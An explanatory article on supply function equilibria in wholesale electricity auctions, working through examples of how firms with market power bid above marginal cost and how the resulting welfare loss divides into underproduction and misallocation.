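# Welfare loss when firms overstate their costs in supply-function markets

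## How a market runs on reported cost curves

In a supply-function market, each seller sends a central operator a supply function, which is a curve showing how much it will supply at each price. The operator adds the curves together, finds the price at which total supply equals demand, and tells each seller how much to produce. Wholesale electricity is the main example. Johari and Tsitsiklis's *Parameterized Supply Function Bidding* lists airline pricing and management consulting contracts among the other applications that economists have modelled this way.

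The operator treats the curves as the sellers' costs. If they are accurate, its calculation finds the cheapest way to meet demand. But sellers choose their own curves, and a seller large enough to move the price can gain by submitting a curve above its true cost. Expensive plants may then run in place of cheaper ones, and some buyers may go without electricity that they value at more than it costs to make. Klemperer and Meyer published the standard model of this behaviour in 1989, and other economists first applied it to electricity in 1992, according to Holmberg and Newbery's *The supply function equilibrium and its policy implications for wholesale electricity auctions* (2010).

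### A day-ahead electricity auction

Grid operators have to keep the supply of electricity equal to consumption at every instant, and many power plants need advance notice to start, so much of the trade happens in an auction the day before delivery. ISO New England's *An Overview of New England's Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) describes the steps of this auction in the six north-eastern US states whose grid the organisation runs.

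Sellers submit offers and buyers submit bids for the next day by 10:30 a.m. A power plant's offer is a list of prices and quantities. Its owner might offer 100 megawatt-hours at $30 each and another 50 at $45 each (one megawatt-hour serves about 1,000 New England homes for an hour). Buyers can also name a maximum price, but most of the demand that clears is fixed, meaning the buyer takes its stated quantity at any price. Software then determines which plants to switch on, and then how much each should produce. The results are a price for each hour and a production schedule for each plant.

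A list of prices and quantities is a stepped supply function. Australian generators, for example, can submit up to ten steps. Economists usually replace the steps with a smooth curve because the algebra is easier.

To add up the curves, the operator picks a price and sums the quantities that sellers offer at that price. The plant above contributes 100 megawatt-hours at a price of $30 and 150 at a price of $45. Repeating this for every price gives the market supply curve, and the market clears where that curve crosses demand.

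A single algorithm, EUPHEMIA, clears Europe's coupled day-ahead market, which covers countries from Portugal to Finland. For simple orders, it sorts offers to sell from the lowest price up and bids to buy from the highest down, according to the *EUPHEMIA Public Description* (PCR PXs, 2024), a document by the power exchanges that own the algorithm. It must accept in full any offer priced below the clearing price and reject any offer priced above it. It may accept an offer exactly at the clearing price in full, in part or not at all, so that the quantities bought and sold are equal. Since October 2025, the market has set a price for every quarter of an hour instead of every hour (ENTSO-E, *What is Single Day-Ahead Coupling?*). Holmberg and Newbery reproduce the curves for one hour on the Amsterdam exchange, around midday on 26 June 2007. The curves crossed at 58.83 euros per megawatt-hour,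 with 1,942.4 megawatts traded.

Under the uniform price rule, every seller whose offer the operator accepts receives the same clearing price, including sellers who asked for much less. Most day-ahead markets use this rule, according to *How competitive are pay-as-bid auction games?* (2025).

Real auctions are more complicated than this in two ways that matter for the theory. Transmission lines can reach capacity, so prices differ by location. Starting a plant also costs money however little it produces, so there may be no single price at which supply equals demand and every seller is content with its schedule. According to *Why Is the European Electricity Auction Often in Equilibrium?* (2025), the European operators compute such a price whenever one exists. Most analyses of market power leave out start-up costs, as do the examples here.

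### Why truthful curves give the efficient outcome

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. For a company that owns several power plants, it normally rises with output because the company runs its cheapest plants first, such as nuclear or hydro, and uses gas or oil turbines only when demand is high.

A price taker is a firm that acts as if its own bid cannot change the market price. At a price of $50, it gains from every unit that costs less than $50 to make and loses on every unit that costs more, so it wants to produce up to the point where its marginal cost is $50. The same reasoning applies at any other price. A price taker therefore loses nothing by submitting its truthful supply function, which is its marginal cost curve read from price to quantity. That curve commits the firm to the output it would have chosen at whatever price the auction reaches.

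When all firms act as price takers and supply equals demand, the market is in competitive equilibrium. This outcome maximises total welfare, which is the value buyers place on what they consume minus the cost of producing it.

- All active firms produce at the same marginal cost, because each has expanded until its marginal cost equals the one market price. If one firm's last unit cost $60 and another firm could make an extra unit for $40, moving that unit across would save $20. At a common marginal cost no such saving exists.
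- The price also equals the value of the last unit to buyers, because buyers go on purchasing until the next unit is worth less to them than the price. No unit goes unproduced that somebody values above its cost, and no unit gets produced that nobody values that highly.

ISO New England's overview has an example of the second condition with stepped curves. Supply and demand cross at 100 megawatt-hours and a price of $40. One more megawatt-hour would cost $40 to produce, and the next buyer in line values it at only $20. One megawatt-hour less would save $40 and deprive a buyer of something worth $50. Either change lowers welfare. (The value jumps from $50 to $20 because the demand curve has steps. On a smooth demand curve the last buyer's value would be exactly the price.)

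Deadweight loss is total welfare at the efficient outcome minus total welfare at the actual one. Payments cancel out, since every dollar a buyer pays goes to a seller. This makes deadweight loss a narrower measure than most electricity customers would choose. A high price can cost them a great deal yet cause little deadweight loss if the same plants keep producing the same amounts.

### The three-firm market

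In a simple example, buyers want exactly 100 units at any price. Firm 1 can produce q units at a cost of q²/2, so its marginal cost is q. Firms 2 and 3 each have a cost of q², so their marginal cost is 2q, twice firm 1's at any given output.

Suppose all three firms submit truthful supply functions. At a price p, firm 1 offers p units, because its marginal cost reaches p at that quantity. Firms 2 and 3 offer p/2 each. Total supply is p + p/2 + p/2 = 2p, and setting this equal to 100 gives a price of 50.

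| | Marginal cost | Truthful supply at price p | Output at p = 50 | Production cost | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | q | p | 50 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Firm 2 | 2q | p/2 | 25 | 625 | 1,250 |
| Firm 3 | 2q | p/2 | 25 | 625 | 1,250 |
| Total | | 2p | 100 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

Each firm's marginal cost is 50 at these outputs. Firms 2 and 3 have higher costs but still produce half the total together, because firm 1's marginal cost would rise above 50 if it took over any of their output.

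Since demand is fixed, buyers get the same 100 units in every outcome and the value of those units never changes. Maximising welfare then comes down to minimising production cost, and deadweight loss is simply total cost minus the lowest possible total cost. It is easy to check that 2,500 is the lowest. Change the three outputs by amounts d₁, d₂ and d₃, which must add up to zero because the total has to stay at 100. Firm 1's cost becomes

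(50 + d₁)²/2 = 1,250 + 50d₁ + d₁²/2,

and firm 2's becomes

(25 + d₂)² = 625 + 50d₂ + d₂²,

with the same form for firm 3. In the sum, the three terms containing 50 cancel, because they equal 50 times (d₁ + d₂ + d₃). What remains is 2,500 plus

deadweight loss = d₁²/2 + d₂² + d₃².

No choice of d's makes this negative, so no other division of the 100 units costs less. The formula also gives the extra cost of any other division. Outputs of 40, 30 and 30 would waste 50 + 25 + 25 = 100, or 4 per cent of the minimum cost. Because the d's are squared, small departures from the efficient division waste very little, but the waste grows quickly as the departures get larger. Moving a single unit from firm 1 to firm 2 wastes only 1.5.

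The same argument holds whenever each firm's marginal cost never falls as its output rises (economists call such costs convex), even if costs aren't quadratic. Any unit added to a firm's competitive output costs at least the market price, and any unit removed saves at most that price, so shifting output between firms cannot lower total cost. Johari and Tsitsiklis prove the result for any number of firms with convex costs and fixed demand, in a market where the operator restricts supply functions to one family.

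A price increase that leaves each firm's output unchanged only transfers money from buyers to firms. If the operator charged buyers 60 per unit and passed the money on to the firms, with outputs still at 50, 25 and 25, buyers would pay 1,000 more, the firms would earn 1,000 more, and deadweight loss would be zero.

### In what sense a high bid is a misreport

The operator sees only the three supply functions the firms submit, not the cost functions in the table. As Xiao, Bandi and Wei describe in *Supply Function Equilibrium in Networked Electricity Markets*, the operator treats each submitted supply function as the firm's marginal cost function and dispatches the firms to minimise total reported cost.

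Suppose firm 1 submits the supply curve p/2 instead of p, as if its marginal cost were 2q, while firms 2 and 3 report truthfully. The three submitted curves are now identical, so total supply is 3p/2, the market clears at a price of 66⅔, and each firm produces 33⅓ units. The operator has correctly minimized total reported cost, which is about 3,333. The true cost is about 2,778, but the same output could have been produced for 2,500 if firm 1 had produced more and the other two less. At the current division, firm 1's true marginal cost is only 33⅓, while that of the other two is 66⅔. The deadweight loss from the misreport is therefore about 278.

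Firm 1's bid is a misreport only in the sense that the operator treats it as a statement of the firm's cost, which it misstates. Submitting it usually breaks no rule. Most electricity markets let a seller name any prices up to a cap, and the bid binds the seller as an offer to trade. The exceptions are mostly in Latin America, where operators dispatch plants on audited costs. In PJM, a large market in the eastern United States, a seller must file a cost-based offer but may also submit a market-based one (FERC 2016). Outsiders often could not check a bid against cost anyway. The Australian Energy Regulator acknowledges in *Economic withholding approach, limitations and results* (2022) that it has limited access to direct information on generators' production costs, and it looks for suspicious bidding by indirect methods.

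Market operators have an argument for expecting honest bids without a rule. According to ISO New England's *Who decides where New England's electricity comes from?* (2026), owners have reason to offer prices close to their actual costs because an owner who bids too high may not be selected. This argument is good for a price taker, since a small plant that asks for more than the clearing price loses the sale and the price barely changes without it. The argument is weaker for firm 1, which lost a third of its sales in the example above but also raised the price by a third on everything it still sold.

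A firm in that position also has to consider its rivals, because the price it can get depends on their curves, and their curves depend on what they expect it to do. Economists usually analyze such situations using the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each participant, from which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. When the choices are the curves that firms submit, this is called a supply function equilibrium. A price taker in a competitive equilibrium treats the price as fixed, whereas a firm in a supply function equilibrium treats the other firms' curves as fixed and knows that its own curve will move the price. The truthful curves p, p/2 and p/2 are best for three price takers, but the same firms may submit different curves once each knows that it can move the price.

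## Why a firm reports costs above its true costs

A firm's residual demand is market demand minus what all other firms supply at each price. In the three-firm market, if firms 2 and 3 report truthfully, they supply a total of p units at a price of p. That leaves 100 − p units for firm 1, which can sell 50 units at a price of 50 or 40 units at a price of 60. It can choose any such combination by submitting a supply curve that passes through that point. Firm 1 therefore faces the same problem as a monopolist whose customers demand 100 − p units.

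Firm 1's profit at price p is its revenue minus its cost, or

p(100 − p) − (100 − p)²/2.

Firm 1's profit is 1,250 at the competitive price of 50, 1,600 at a price of 60, and 1,400 at a price of 80. It is highest, at about 1,667, when the price is 66⅔. Firm 1's earlier misreport, p/2, led to this price, so the bid that wasted 278 in resources also raised the firm's profit by a third.

### The markup formula

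If a firm raises the price by one cent, it gains a cent on every unit it still sells. But it also loses some sales, because its rivals supply more at the higher price and buyers may take less. On each lost unit, it gives up the markup, the price minus its marginal cost. The firm's best price is where the gain equals the loss.

Write a prime for a slope, so that Sⱼ′ is the number of extra units firm j offers when the price rises by one dollar, D′ is the change in market demand, and Cᵢ′ is firm i's marginal cost. A one-dollar rise then costs firm i the sum of its rivals' Sⱼ′ in sales, plus whatever buyers cut back. Since D′ is zero or negative, the cutback is −D′. Setting gain equal to loss and rearranging gives

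markup = p − Cᵢ′(qᵢ) = qᵢ / (sum of rivals' Sⱼ′ − D′).

Newbery (2008), in *Analytic Solutions for Supply Function Equilibria*, reaches the same condition by differentiating the profit function.

A firm's profit-maximizing markup equals its output divided by the number of units it loses per dollar of price increase. A company selling 1,000 megawatts gains ten times as much from a given price rise as one selling 100, so it is willing to give up more sales to get it. In electricity, consumers usually cut back little when the price rises, because most of them don't see the hourly price, so the markup is limited mainly by rivals' willingness to expand output. If rivals are already at full capacity, they can't produce more when the price rises, and if demand is also fixed, only a price cap limits the markup.

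The Lerner index is the markup divided by the price. Holmberg and Newbery use it to write the condition as the textbook rule for a monopolist, applied to residual demand. The Lerner index equals one divided by the elasticity of residual demand, which is the percentage fall in the firm's sales when the price rises by one per cent. At a price of 66⅔, firm 1 has a marginal cost of 33⅓ and an elasticity of 2, so its Lerner index is one half.

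### One curve for every level of demand

Sellers usually bid before they know demand, and a supply curve lets their output adjust to it. If a firm knew demand for certain, it could do equally well by naming a single price or a single quantity, as Genc (2010) points out in *Equilibrium Predictions in Wholesale Electricity Markets*.

Suppose firm 1's rivals still report truthfully. To build its best curve, firm 1 repeats the calculation above for each level of demand. If demand is 60, its best price is 40 and it sells 20 units. If demand is 100, its best price is 66⅔ and it sells 33⅓ units, and if demand is 150, its best price is 100 and it sells 50 units. All three points lie on the curve p/2. By submitting that curve, firm 1 earns the same profit at every level of demand as it would if it had seen demand before bidding.

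A firm choosing its supply curve doesn't need to know how likely each level of demand is. In *Finding Supply Function Equilibria with Asymmetric Firms*, Anderson and Hu show that, for firms with different costs, a curve that meets the markup condition at every price is best whatever the probabilities. The same reasoning applies to demand that varies predictably. In the old England and Wales market, a generator's offers had to stand for all 48 half-hours of a day, so one curve had to cover both overnight demand and the evening peak.

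The firm can ignore the probabilities of different demand levels only if changes in demand shift the demand curve sideways without changing its slope. The best points must also form a curve that never slopes downwards, since electricity auctions require firms to offer at least as much at higher prices. Where the best points would slope downwards, the firm has to offer a constant quantity over some range of prices, and the probabilities then affect its choice.

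Under the formula, a firm bids its first unit at cost and marks up later units by increasing amounts. On the curve p/2, firm 1 asks a price of 20 for its 10th unit, which costs 10 to make, and 60 for its 30th, which costs 30. The markup grows with output because the firm gains from a higher price only on the units it sells. A higher price would earn firm 1 almost nothing when demand is so low that it sells almost nothing, but when it sells 30 units, its bid on the 30th also affects what it receives for the other 29.

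Anderson and Hu prove more generally that, in equilibrium, a firm offers nothing until the price reaches the marginal cost of its first unit, and that above that point the price always exceeds its marginal cost. The markup rises in proportion to output only if all the curves are straight, because otherwise the slopes of rivals' supply curves change as output rises. Holmberg and Newbery find that the markup normally grows faster than output.

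### How rivals reply

When one firm overstates its costs, the other firms have a reason to overstate theirs by more. Suppose firm 1 submits p/2 and firm 3 is still truthful. Firm 2's rivals then have a combined slope of 1, so firm 2's best markup equals its output. Its marginal cost is 2q, which gives p = 3q, so its best curve is p/3 instead of the truthful p/2. If firm 3 makes the same change, the combined slope of firm 1's rivals falls from 1 to ⅔. Firm 1 then loses fewer sales by raising the price, and its best markup per unit of output rises from 1 to 1.5.

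This doesn't go on forever. According to Anderson and Hu, the economist Aleksandr Rudkevich showed that firms restricted to straight-line curves converge quickly on an equilibrium if each keeps replying to the others' latest curves. In a supply function equilibrium, every firm's markup condition holds at every price the market can reach. (The model assumes that each firm can predict its rivals' curves, which in practice means knowing their costs.)

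With N identical firms that all submit the same curve S, the rivals' combined slope is (N − 1)S′. Putting this into the markup condition and solving for S′ gives

S′(p) = [ S(p) / (p − C′(S(p))) + D′(p) ] / (N − 1).

Klemperer and Meyer (1989) introduced this equation in *Supply Function Equilibria in Oligopoly under Uncertainty*. For any price and quantity, it gives the slope that an equilibrium curve through that point must have. But it does not determine which points the curve passes through, so in general many curves satisfy it.

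### The equal-firms market

In a second example, the equation can be solved by hand. Demand is 100 − p, so buyers now cut back as the price rises. Each of N equal firms has marginal cost Nq at output q. The factor N keeps the industry's costs the same however many firms there are, because firms that split a total output of Q equally each make Q/N at a marginal cost of Q. Truthful firms would supply p/N each and p in total. Supply equals demand when p = 100 − p, so the competitive price and output are both 50.

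Now look for an equilibrium in which total supply is Bp, where B is a number to be found. It would be 1 if all firms were truthful. Each firm supplies Bp/N, at a marginal cost of Bp, so its markup is (1 − B)p. Its rivals' combined slope is (N − 1)B/N, and buyers cut back by one unit per dollar. The markup condition becomes

Bp/N = (1 − B)p × [ (N − 1)B/N + 1 ].

The price cancels, which confirms that the same straight line is best at every level of demand. Multiplying out leaves

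(N − 1)B² + 2B − N = 0.

For two firms this is B² + 2B − 2 = 0, whose positive solution is B = √3 − 1, or about 0.732. Setting 0.732p equal to 100 − p gives a price of 57.7, compared with 50 if both firms reported their true costs.

| Two equal firms | Truthful curves | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Total supply at price p | p | 0.732p |
| Price | 50 | 57.7 |
| Output of each firm | 25 | 21.1 |
| Marginal cost of each firm | 50 | 42.3 |
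| Markup | 0 | 15.5 |
| Profit of each firm | 625 | 774 |

Each firm reports a marginal cost of about 2.73q, which is 37 per cent above its true marginal cost of 2q. Its Lerner index is 1 − B, or 0.27. Setting N = 1 in the equation gives B = ½ and the monopoly price of 66⅔. As N grows, B rises towards 1.

Stephen Turnbull studied straight-line equilibria under uncertain demand six years before Klemperer and Meyer, in *Choosing duopoly solutions by consistent conjectures and by uncertainty* (1983), but his lines did not pass through the origin as theirs did. In February 2026, Zimper's *Resolving the friction between Turnbull's (1983) and Klemperer-Meyer's (1989) Nash equilibria* traced the difference to a mathematical error in Turnbull's paper. With the error corrected, both models give the same line through the origin. This fits the result about first units, since a firm whose marginal cost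 starts at zero should start offering output at a price of zero.

### Why many prices can be equilibria

If demand is certain to be 100 − p, the two equal firms have many other equilibria. The market reaches only one point on each firm's curve, so the firm is indifferent about the rest of the curve. But the slope at that point matters to its rival, because it determines how many sales the rival would lose by raising the price. Almost any price can therefore be an equilibrium if both curves have the right slope where the market clears.

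Take a price of 52. Buyers want 48 units, so each firm makes 24 at a marginal cost of 48, and its markup is 4. For that to be its best choice, it has to lose 24/4 = 6 units per dollar. Buyers account for one of these, so the rival's curve needs a slope of 5. If both firms submit the curve 24 + 5(p − 52), neither can do better by changing its own. Other prices need other slopes:

| Price | Output of each firm | Marginal cost | Markup | Slope each curve needs |
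|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 24 | 48 | 4 | 5 |
| 55 | 22.5 | 45 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 57.7 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 15.5 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

When the equilibrium price is 60, each firm's supply curve has zero slope, so the firm would supply 20 units at any price. This is the Cournot outcome, in which firms fix their quantities. A firm can then raise the price without its rival producing more, so only buyers' response limits the increase. Equilibrium prices above 60 would require downward-sloping supply curves.

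At the other end, the slope grows without limit as the price approaches 50. A firm with an infinite slope offers any amount at one price, as in Joseph Bertrand's model, where firms set prices instead of quantities. A rival that charged slightly more would lose all its sales, so its best markup is zero. Every equilibrium with upward-sloping curves lies between these two extremes. Klemperer and Meyer find that supply responds less to price, and the outcome is closer to Cournot's, when there are fewer firms or when marginal cost rises more steeply relative to demand.

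Free entry can rule out the high prices. Grossman (1981), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Industrial Organization of Markets with Large Fixed Costs*, also let firms choose supply functions with demand certain, but assumed that new firms could enter freely. The competitive equilibrium, where it exists, is then always a Nash equilibrium, and under weak assumptions it is the only one. This result depends on the threat of entry, and according to Roger and Sun (2023), in *Supply function equilibrium with non-convexities*, it disappears when fixed costs are sunk, meaning that a firm cannot recover them by leaving. The cost of building a power station is mostly sunk, so Grossman's result probably gives little reason to expect competitive prices in electricity markets.

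### How uncertain demand narrows the set

The curve 24 + 5(p − 52) works only because demand is certain. Suppose demand might also turn out to be 120 − p. If both firms had submitted this curve, the market would then clear at a price of about 53.8, and each firm would produce 33.1 units at a marginal cost of 66.2. Each firm would lose money on its last units, so it would want a different curve.

When demand can take any value in a range, the market can reach every point on the corresponding part of the curve, so the slope must satisfy the Klemperer-Meyer equation at each of them. Once one point is fixed, the equation determines the rest of the curve. Many of the resulting curves reach either the marginal cost line or the Cournot line, which marks the quantities firms would choose if their rivals' outputs were fixed. Beyond either line the curve would have to slope downwards, so it can be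 an equilibrium only if demand never gets that high.

As a result, the range of equilibria depends on peak demand. Suppose the two equal firms face demand that varies up to 200 − p. At that peak, the equilibrium price can be anything from 100 (competitive) to 120 (Cournot). But solving the equation shows that when demand is 100 − p, the price in every symmetric equilibrium is within 0.01 of 57.7. The other supply curves lie almost on top of the straight one at low prices and bend away from it only as demand nears its peak.

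The range does not always narrow this much. If the two firms had no production costs, Newbery's solution would allow any price from 0 to about 18 when demand is 100 − p and peak demand is still 200 − p. If peak demand were 100 − p, the range would be 0 to 33. The range also depends on the number of firms. Newbery reproduces an estimate that he and Richard Green made for England and Wales in 1990, in which the range of possible curves is far smaller with five generating companies than with the actual two.

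### What selects a single equilibrium

Klemperer and Meyer answer this by letting demand be arbitrarily high. In the equal-firms market, every curve except the straight one eventually runs into one of the two lines, so only the straight one remains possible if demand has no upper limit. But demand in real markets is limited, and so is the amount firms can supply.

Capacity limits offer a more realistic answer. Holmberg (2008), in *Unique Supply Function Equilibrium with Capacity Constraints*, proves that there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium if the firms are identical, demand does not respond to price, there is a price cap, and there is some chance that demand will use up all capacity. The argument depends on where the curve ends:

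- If the firms ran out of capacity at a price below the cap, each could ask more for its last units without losing any sales when demand is highest, because its rivals would have nothing left to offer.
- If they all held back a block of capacity to sell at the cap itself, each could ask slightly less and sell its whole block first.

Each curve must therefore reach the cap exactly when the firm reaches full capacity. That fixes one point, and the equation gives the rest.

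With three firms and no production costs, for example, the price is the cap multiplied by the square of the share of capacity in use. It is 1 per cent of the cap when a tenth of capacity is in use, 25 per cent at half, and 81 per cent at nine-tenths. Roger and Sun extend the uniqueness result to demand that responds to price.

The chance of a shortage can be arbitrarily small but not zero. Holmberg and Newbery put it at roughly 0.1 per cent per half-hour in Britain in the early 1990s, when spare capacity was 10 per cent, although they consider the estimate very uncertain. If capacity is always sufficient, several equilibria generally remain. Genc and Reynolds (2010), in *Supply Function Equilibria with Capacity Constraints and Pivotal Suppliers*, show that the equilibria with the lowest prices disappear as spare capacity shrinks.

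Roger and Sun show that if each firm must pay a fixed start-up cost to operate, this kind of equilibrium may not exist, because a firm can always gain by also offering a larger quantity at a lower price. It does exist if the auction accepts only curves that never slope downwards and demand is always high enough for every firm to cover its fixed cost.

Economists have also tried to work out which of the equilibria firms would settle on. Green and Newbery argued in 1992 that identical firms should pick the most profitable one. But as Genc and Reynolds report, this predicted prices well above those in the England and Wales market. Ross Baldick and William Hogan argued instead that equilibria with higher prices than the straight-line one are unstable. If firms drift from such an equilibrium to straight-line bids, their best replies take them further away, towards the straight-line equilibrium.

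Newbery disagrees with Baldick and Hogan. He points out that no firm gains by being the only one to leave a high-price equilibrium, and that the instability depends on the kind of drift they chose. A firm that raises its bids might instead be inviting its rivals to follow it to a more profitable equilibrium. For the two equal firms, the disagreement makes a noticeable difference only near peak demand, because the equilibrium prices are almost the same at lower demand.

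## The two losses: too little output and the wrong firms producing

When the two equal firms bid above cost, the price rises from 50 to 57.7 and total output falls from 50 units to 42.3. Buyers pay about 7.7 more for each of the 42.3 units they still buy, or 327 in total. The firms receive all of that money, so it is only a transfer.

The underproduction loss comes from the 7.7 units that buyers give up. Buyers valued these units at between 50 and 57.7 each, and the firms could have made them for between 42.3 and 50. The gap between value and cost narrows from 15.5 at an output of 42.3 to zero at an output of 50, so the loss is the area of a triangle, ½ × 7.7 × 15.5, or about 60. Buyers and firms each bear half of it. Overall, buyers are worse off by 357 and the firms are better off by 297.

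Markups that differ between firms can also waste resources without changing total output. Suppose a large generator could make one more unit at a cost of 45 but asks 70, while a small one could make it at a cost of 60 and asks 65. The operator takes the small generator's unit, and the extra 15 in production cost is the misallocation loss.

To measure the two losses separately, write V(Q) for the value buyers place on Q units, Cmin(Q) for the lowest cost at which the industry could make them, and Q* for the efficient output. Then

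underproduction loss = [V(Q*) − Cmin(Q*)] − [V(Q) − Cmin(Q)]

misallocation loss = actual cost of Q − Cmin(Q).

The underproduction loss is the welfare that would still be lost if the firms produced their actual total output at the lowest possible cost. The misallocation loss is the amount by which their actual production cost exceeds that minimum, and the two losses add up to the deadweight loss. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, similarly divide actual electricity bills into production costs, the profits that price takers would have earned, and the payments due to market power. They then split production costs into the necessary minimum and the excess.

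### When only one of the losses occurs

If firms with the same costs submit the same supply curve, they produce the same amount at the same marginal cost, so the welfare loss comes entirely from producing too little, however large their markups.

If the firms are equal and demand is fixed, there is no waste, because total cost is still at its minimum. Li, Chen and Dahleh (2015) show this in *Demand Response Using Linear Supply Function Bidding*, where each of n firms submits a straight-line supply function through the origin. The equilibrium price is (n − 1)/(n − 2) times the competitive price, which makes it twice the competitive price with three firms and an eighth above it with ten.

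Misallocation therefore depends on differences in markups, not on their general level. In *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) compare multi-unit auctions with single-item auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. In the single-item case, every bidder offers less than the item is worth to it, but if all bidders follow the same rule, the one with the highest value still wins. When a uniform-price auction sells many units, bidders reduce their bids further below value on later units than on earlier ones, which almost always leads to an inefficient division of the goods. Electricity sellers similarly add larger markups to their later units, so a low-cost firm's 40th unit can lose to a high-cost firm's 20th even when the 40th costs less to produce.

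There are exceptions in both directions. Firms of different sizes cause no misallocation if every unit costs the same to make, whoever makes it. Equal firms with rising marginal costs can cause some if they choose their bids at random, as Holmberg and Newbery point out, because their curves then differ on any given day. (Random bidding can be an equilibrium when the auction allows only a few large steps.)

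If demand is fixed but firms differ, all the waste is misallocation. Electricity demand is close to fixed in the short run. Holmberg and Newbery cite estimates of its elasticity between 0.05 and 0.4, meaning that a 10 per cent price rise cuts consumption by 0.5 to 4 per cent.

Underproduction can still matter in electricity despite these low figures, because firms choose larger markups when buyers respond less. Holmberg and Newbery show that if equal firms have constant marginal costs and no price cap binds, the underproduction loss is the same share of profit however much buyers respond. Halving buyers' response to price doubles the equilibrium markup at a given output. The loss is one half times the response per dollar times the square of the markup, so it doubles, as does profit.

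### The three-firm market in equilibrium

In the three-firm market, demand is fixed at 100 and the firms' marginal costs are q, 2q and 2q. Suppose each firm submits a curve of the form q = bp and chooses only the number b. If the firms reported their costs truthfully, they would choose 1, ½ and ½.

Li and colleagues designed their version of this market for electricity customers whom a utility pays to cut consumption during a shortage. *Mechanism Design for Efficient Nash Equilibrium in Oligopolistic Markets*, by Lin, Wang and You, applies the same model to firms that supply a fixed demand. Firms may submit only straight lines, but the equilibrium below would still be an equilibrium if they could submit any curve, because a firm's best reply to straight lines is also a straight line, as it was for firm 1 earlier.

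By the markup formula, a firm's markup is its output divided by its rivals' combined slope. At price p the rivals sell the other 100 − qᵢ units between them, so their combined slope is (100 − qᵢ)/p. Substituting this and dividing by the price gives

Lerner index = qᵢ / (100 − qᵢ).

A firm with 25 per cent of the market has a Lerner index of one third, and a firm with 40 per cent has an index of two thirds. At 50 per cent the index would be 1, which is impossible for a firm with positive marginal cost, so every firm must sell less than half of total demand. Two firms cannot meet total demand under this limit, which is why Li and colleagues find no equilibrium with only two firms. They find exactly one equilibrium with three or more.

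The index also gives each firm's marginal cost as p(100 − 2qᵢ)/(100 − qᵢ). All firms receive the same price, so

q₁(100 − q₁)/(100 − 2q₁) = 2q₂(100 − q₂)/(100 − 2q₂).

Firms 2 and 3 are identical and sell (100 − q₁)/2 each. Putting that in for q₂ reduces the equation to

q₁² + 25q₁ − 2,500 = 0,

and the positive solution is 39.0. Firms 2 and 3 produce 30.5 each, and the price is 108.6.

| | Bid | Output | Marginal cost | Lerner index | Production cost | Profit |
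|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 0.36p | 39.0 | 39.0 | 0.64 | 762 | 3,476 |
| Firm 2 | 0.28p | 30.5 | 61.0 | 0.44 | 929 | 2,380 |
| Firm 3 | 0.28p | 30.5 | 61.0 | 0.44 | 929 | 2,380 |
| Total | | 100 | | | 2,620 | 8,236 |

Production cost is 120 (4.8 per cent) above the minimum of 2,500, while the price is more than double its competitive level of 50. Buyers pay 5,856 more than in competitive equilibrium. Of this, 5,736 is extra profit and the remaining 120 is waste.

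The price rises so much more than the cost because the price depends on how much the firms overstate their costs, while the waste depends on how unevenly they do so. Firm 1 reports 2.8 times its true marginal cost, and the others report 1.8 times theirs. If all three had reported exactly twice their marginal costs, the price would have been 100 and the waste zero.

Waste can even fall when the price rises. When only firm 1 overstates its costs, bidding p/2, the price is 66⅔ and the waste is 278. When firms 2 and 3 also mark up their bids, the price rises by another 42, but some output moves back to firm 1 and the waste falls by more than half. Judging efficiency by price would therefore rank these two cases in the wrong order.

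Li and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium outputs are the ones an operator would choose if it minimised total cost with each firm's marginal cost multiplied by (100 − qᵢ)/(100 − 2qᵢ). This factor is 1.5 for a firm producing 25 units and grows without limit as output approaches 50. It affects firm 1 most, because that firm ought to produce 50 units. The waste can far exceed 4.8% if one firm has much lower costs than all the others.

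### Five unequal generators in England and Wales

In real markets, firms are unequal and buyers respond somewhat to price, so both losses occur together. Holmberg and Newbery estimate both losses in a simulation of England and Wales in 1999. Five companies bid strategically: National Power, PowerGen, Eastern, AES and Edison Mission Energy. In the model, their marginal costs rise roughly in a straight line, and the nuclear companies, BNFL and British Energy, always run and never set the price. Anderson and Hu first calculated the equilibrium curves, and Holmberg reproduced them with a different numerical method.

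At low prices only National Power and PowerGen produce, because the other three companies' plants have higher starting costs. The HHI therefore varies between 5,000, the value for two equal firms, and 2,000, the value for five.

The misallocation loss peaks at 4 per cent of profits when the five companies together produce about 4 gigawatts. At that output, National Power and PowerGen have much larger outputs and markups than their three rivals, so the operator accepts some of the rivals' more expensive plant ahead of cheaper plant that the two leaders have marked up. The loss is about 2 per cent of profits over most of the middle range of output. It is smaller at low output because the two leaders have no smaller rivals to lose sales to, and at high output because the smallest firms have little capacity left to displace other firms' plant.

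The underproduction loss is high when only two firms compete, falls as the others start producing, and rises steeply once AES and Edison Mission Energy reach full capacity and can no longer increase output in response to a higher price.

The two losses are of the same order of magnitude, which Holmberg and Newbery consider notable because the five companies had fairly similar costs and capacities. They expect misallocation to dominate in markets with more unequal firms, especially if the smallest firms, which have the lowest markups, own a large share of the expensive plants.

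Their percentages look small partly because they are shares of profit, which the markups inflate. In the three-firm market, the same waste of 120 is 4.8 per cent of the minimum cost but only 1.5 per cent of equilibrium profits. On the other hand, the simulation assumes that the firms have sold nothing in advance, and forward sales reduce the incentive to raise the price. It also uses predicted bids rather than actual ones, so estimates from real bids are a better guide to the size of the losses.

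### Entry and the choice of power stations

Both losses are measured for the existing power stations. In the longer run, markups also affect which stations companies build, and a static measure does not include that effect.

Privatisation in 1990 left England and Wales with two dominant generators. *Competition in the British Electricity Spot Market* (Green and Newbery, 1992) simulated how the market might develop by 1994. Holmberg and Newbery report that, in these simulations, two generators without new rivals cause an average deadweight loss of 8.5 to 9.8 per cent of profits. When new companies can build gas-fired stations, each incumbent's market share falls to 26 per cent and the loss falls to 4.9 per cent of profits.

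Entry nearly halves the loss by the static measure. But Green and Newbery describe the entry as excessive, meaning that companies build stations that cost more than they are worth to society. The 4.9 per cent excludes the cost of building them. High prices attract new companies, which spend the money from buyers on unnecessary plant, so some of what looked like a transfer is wasted.

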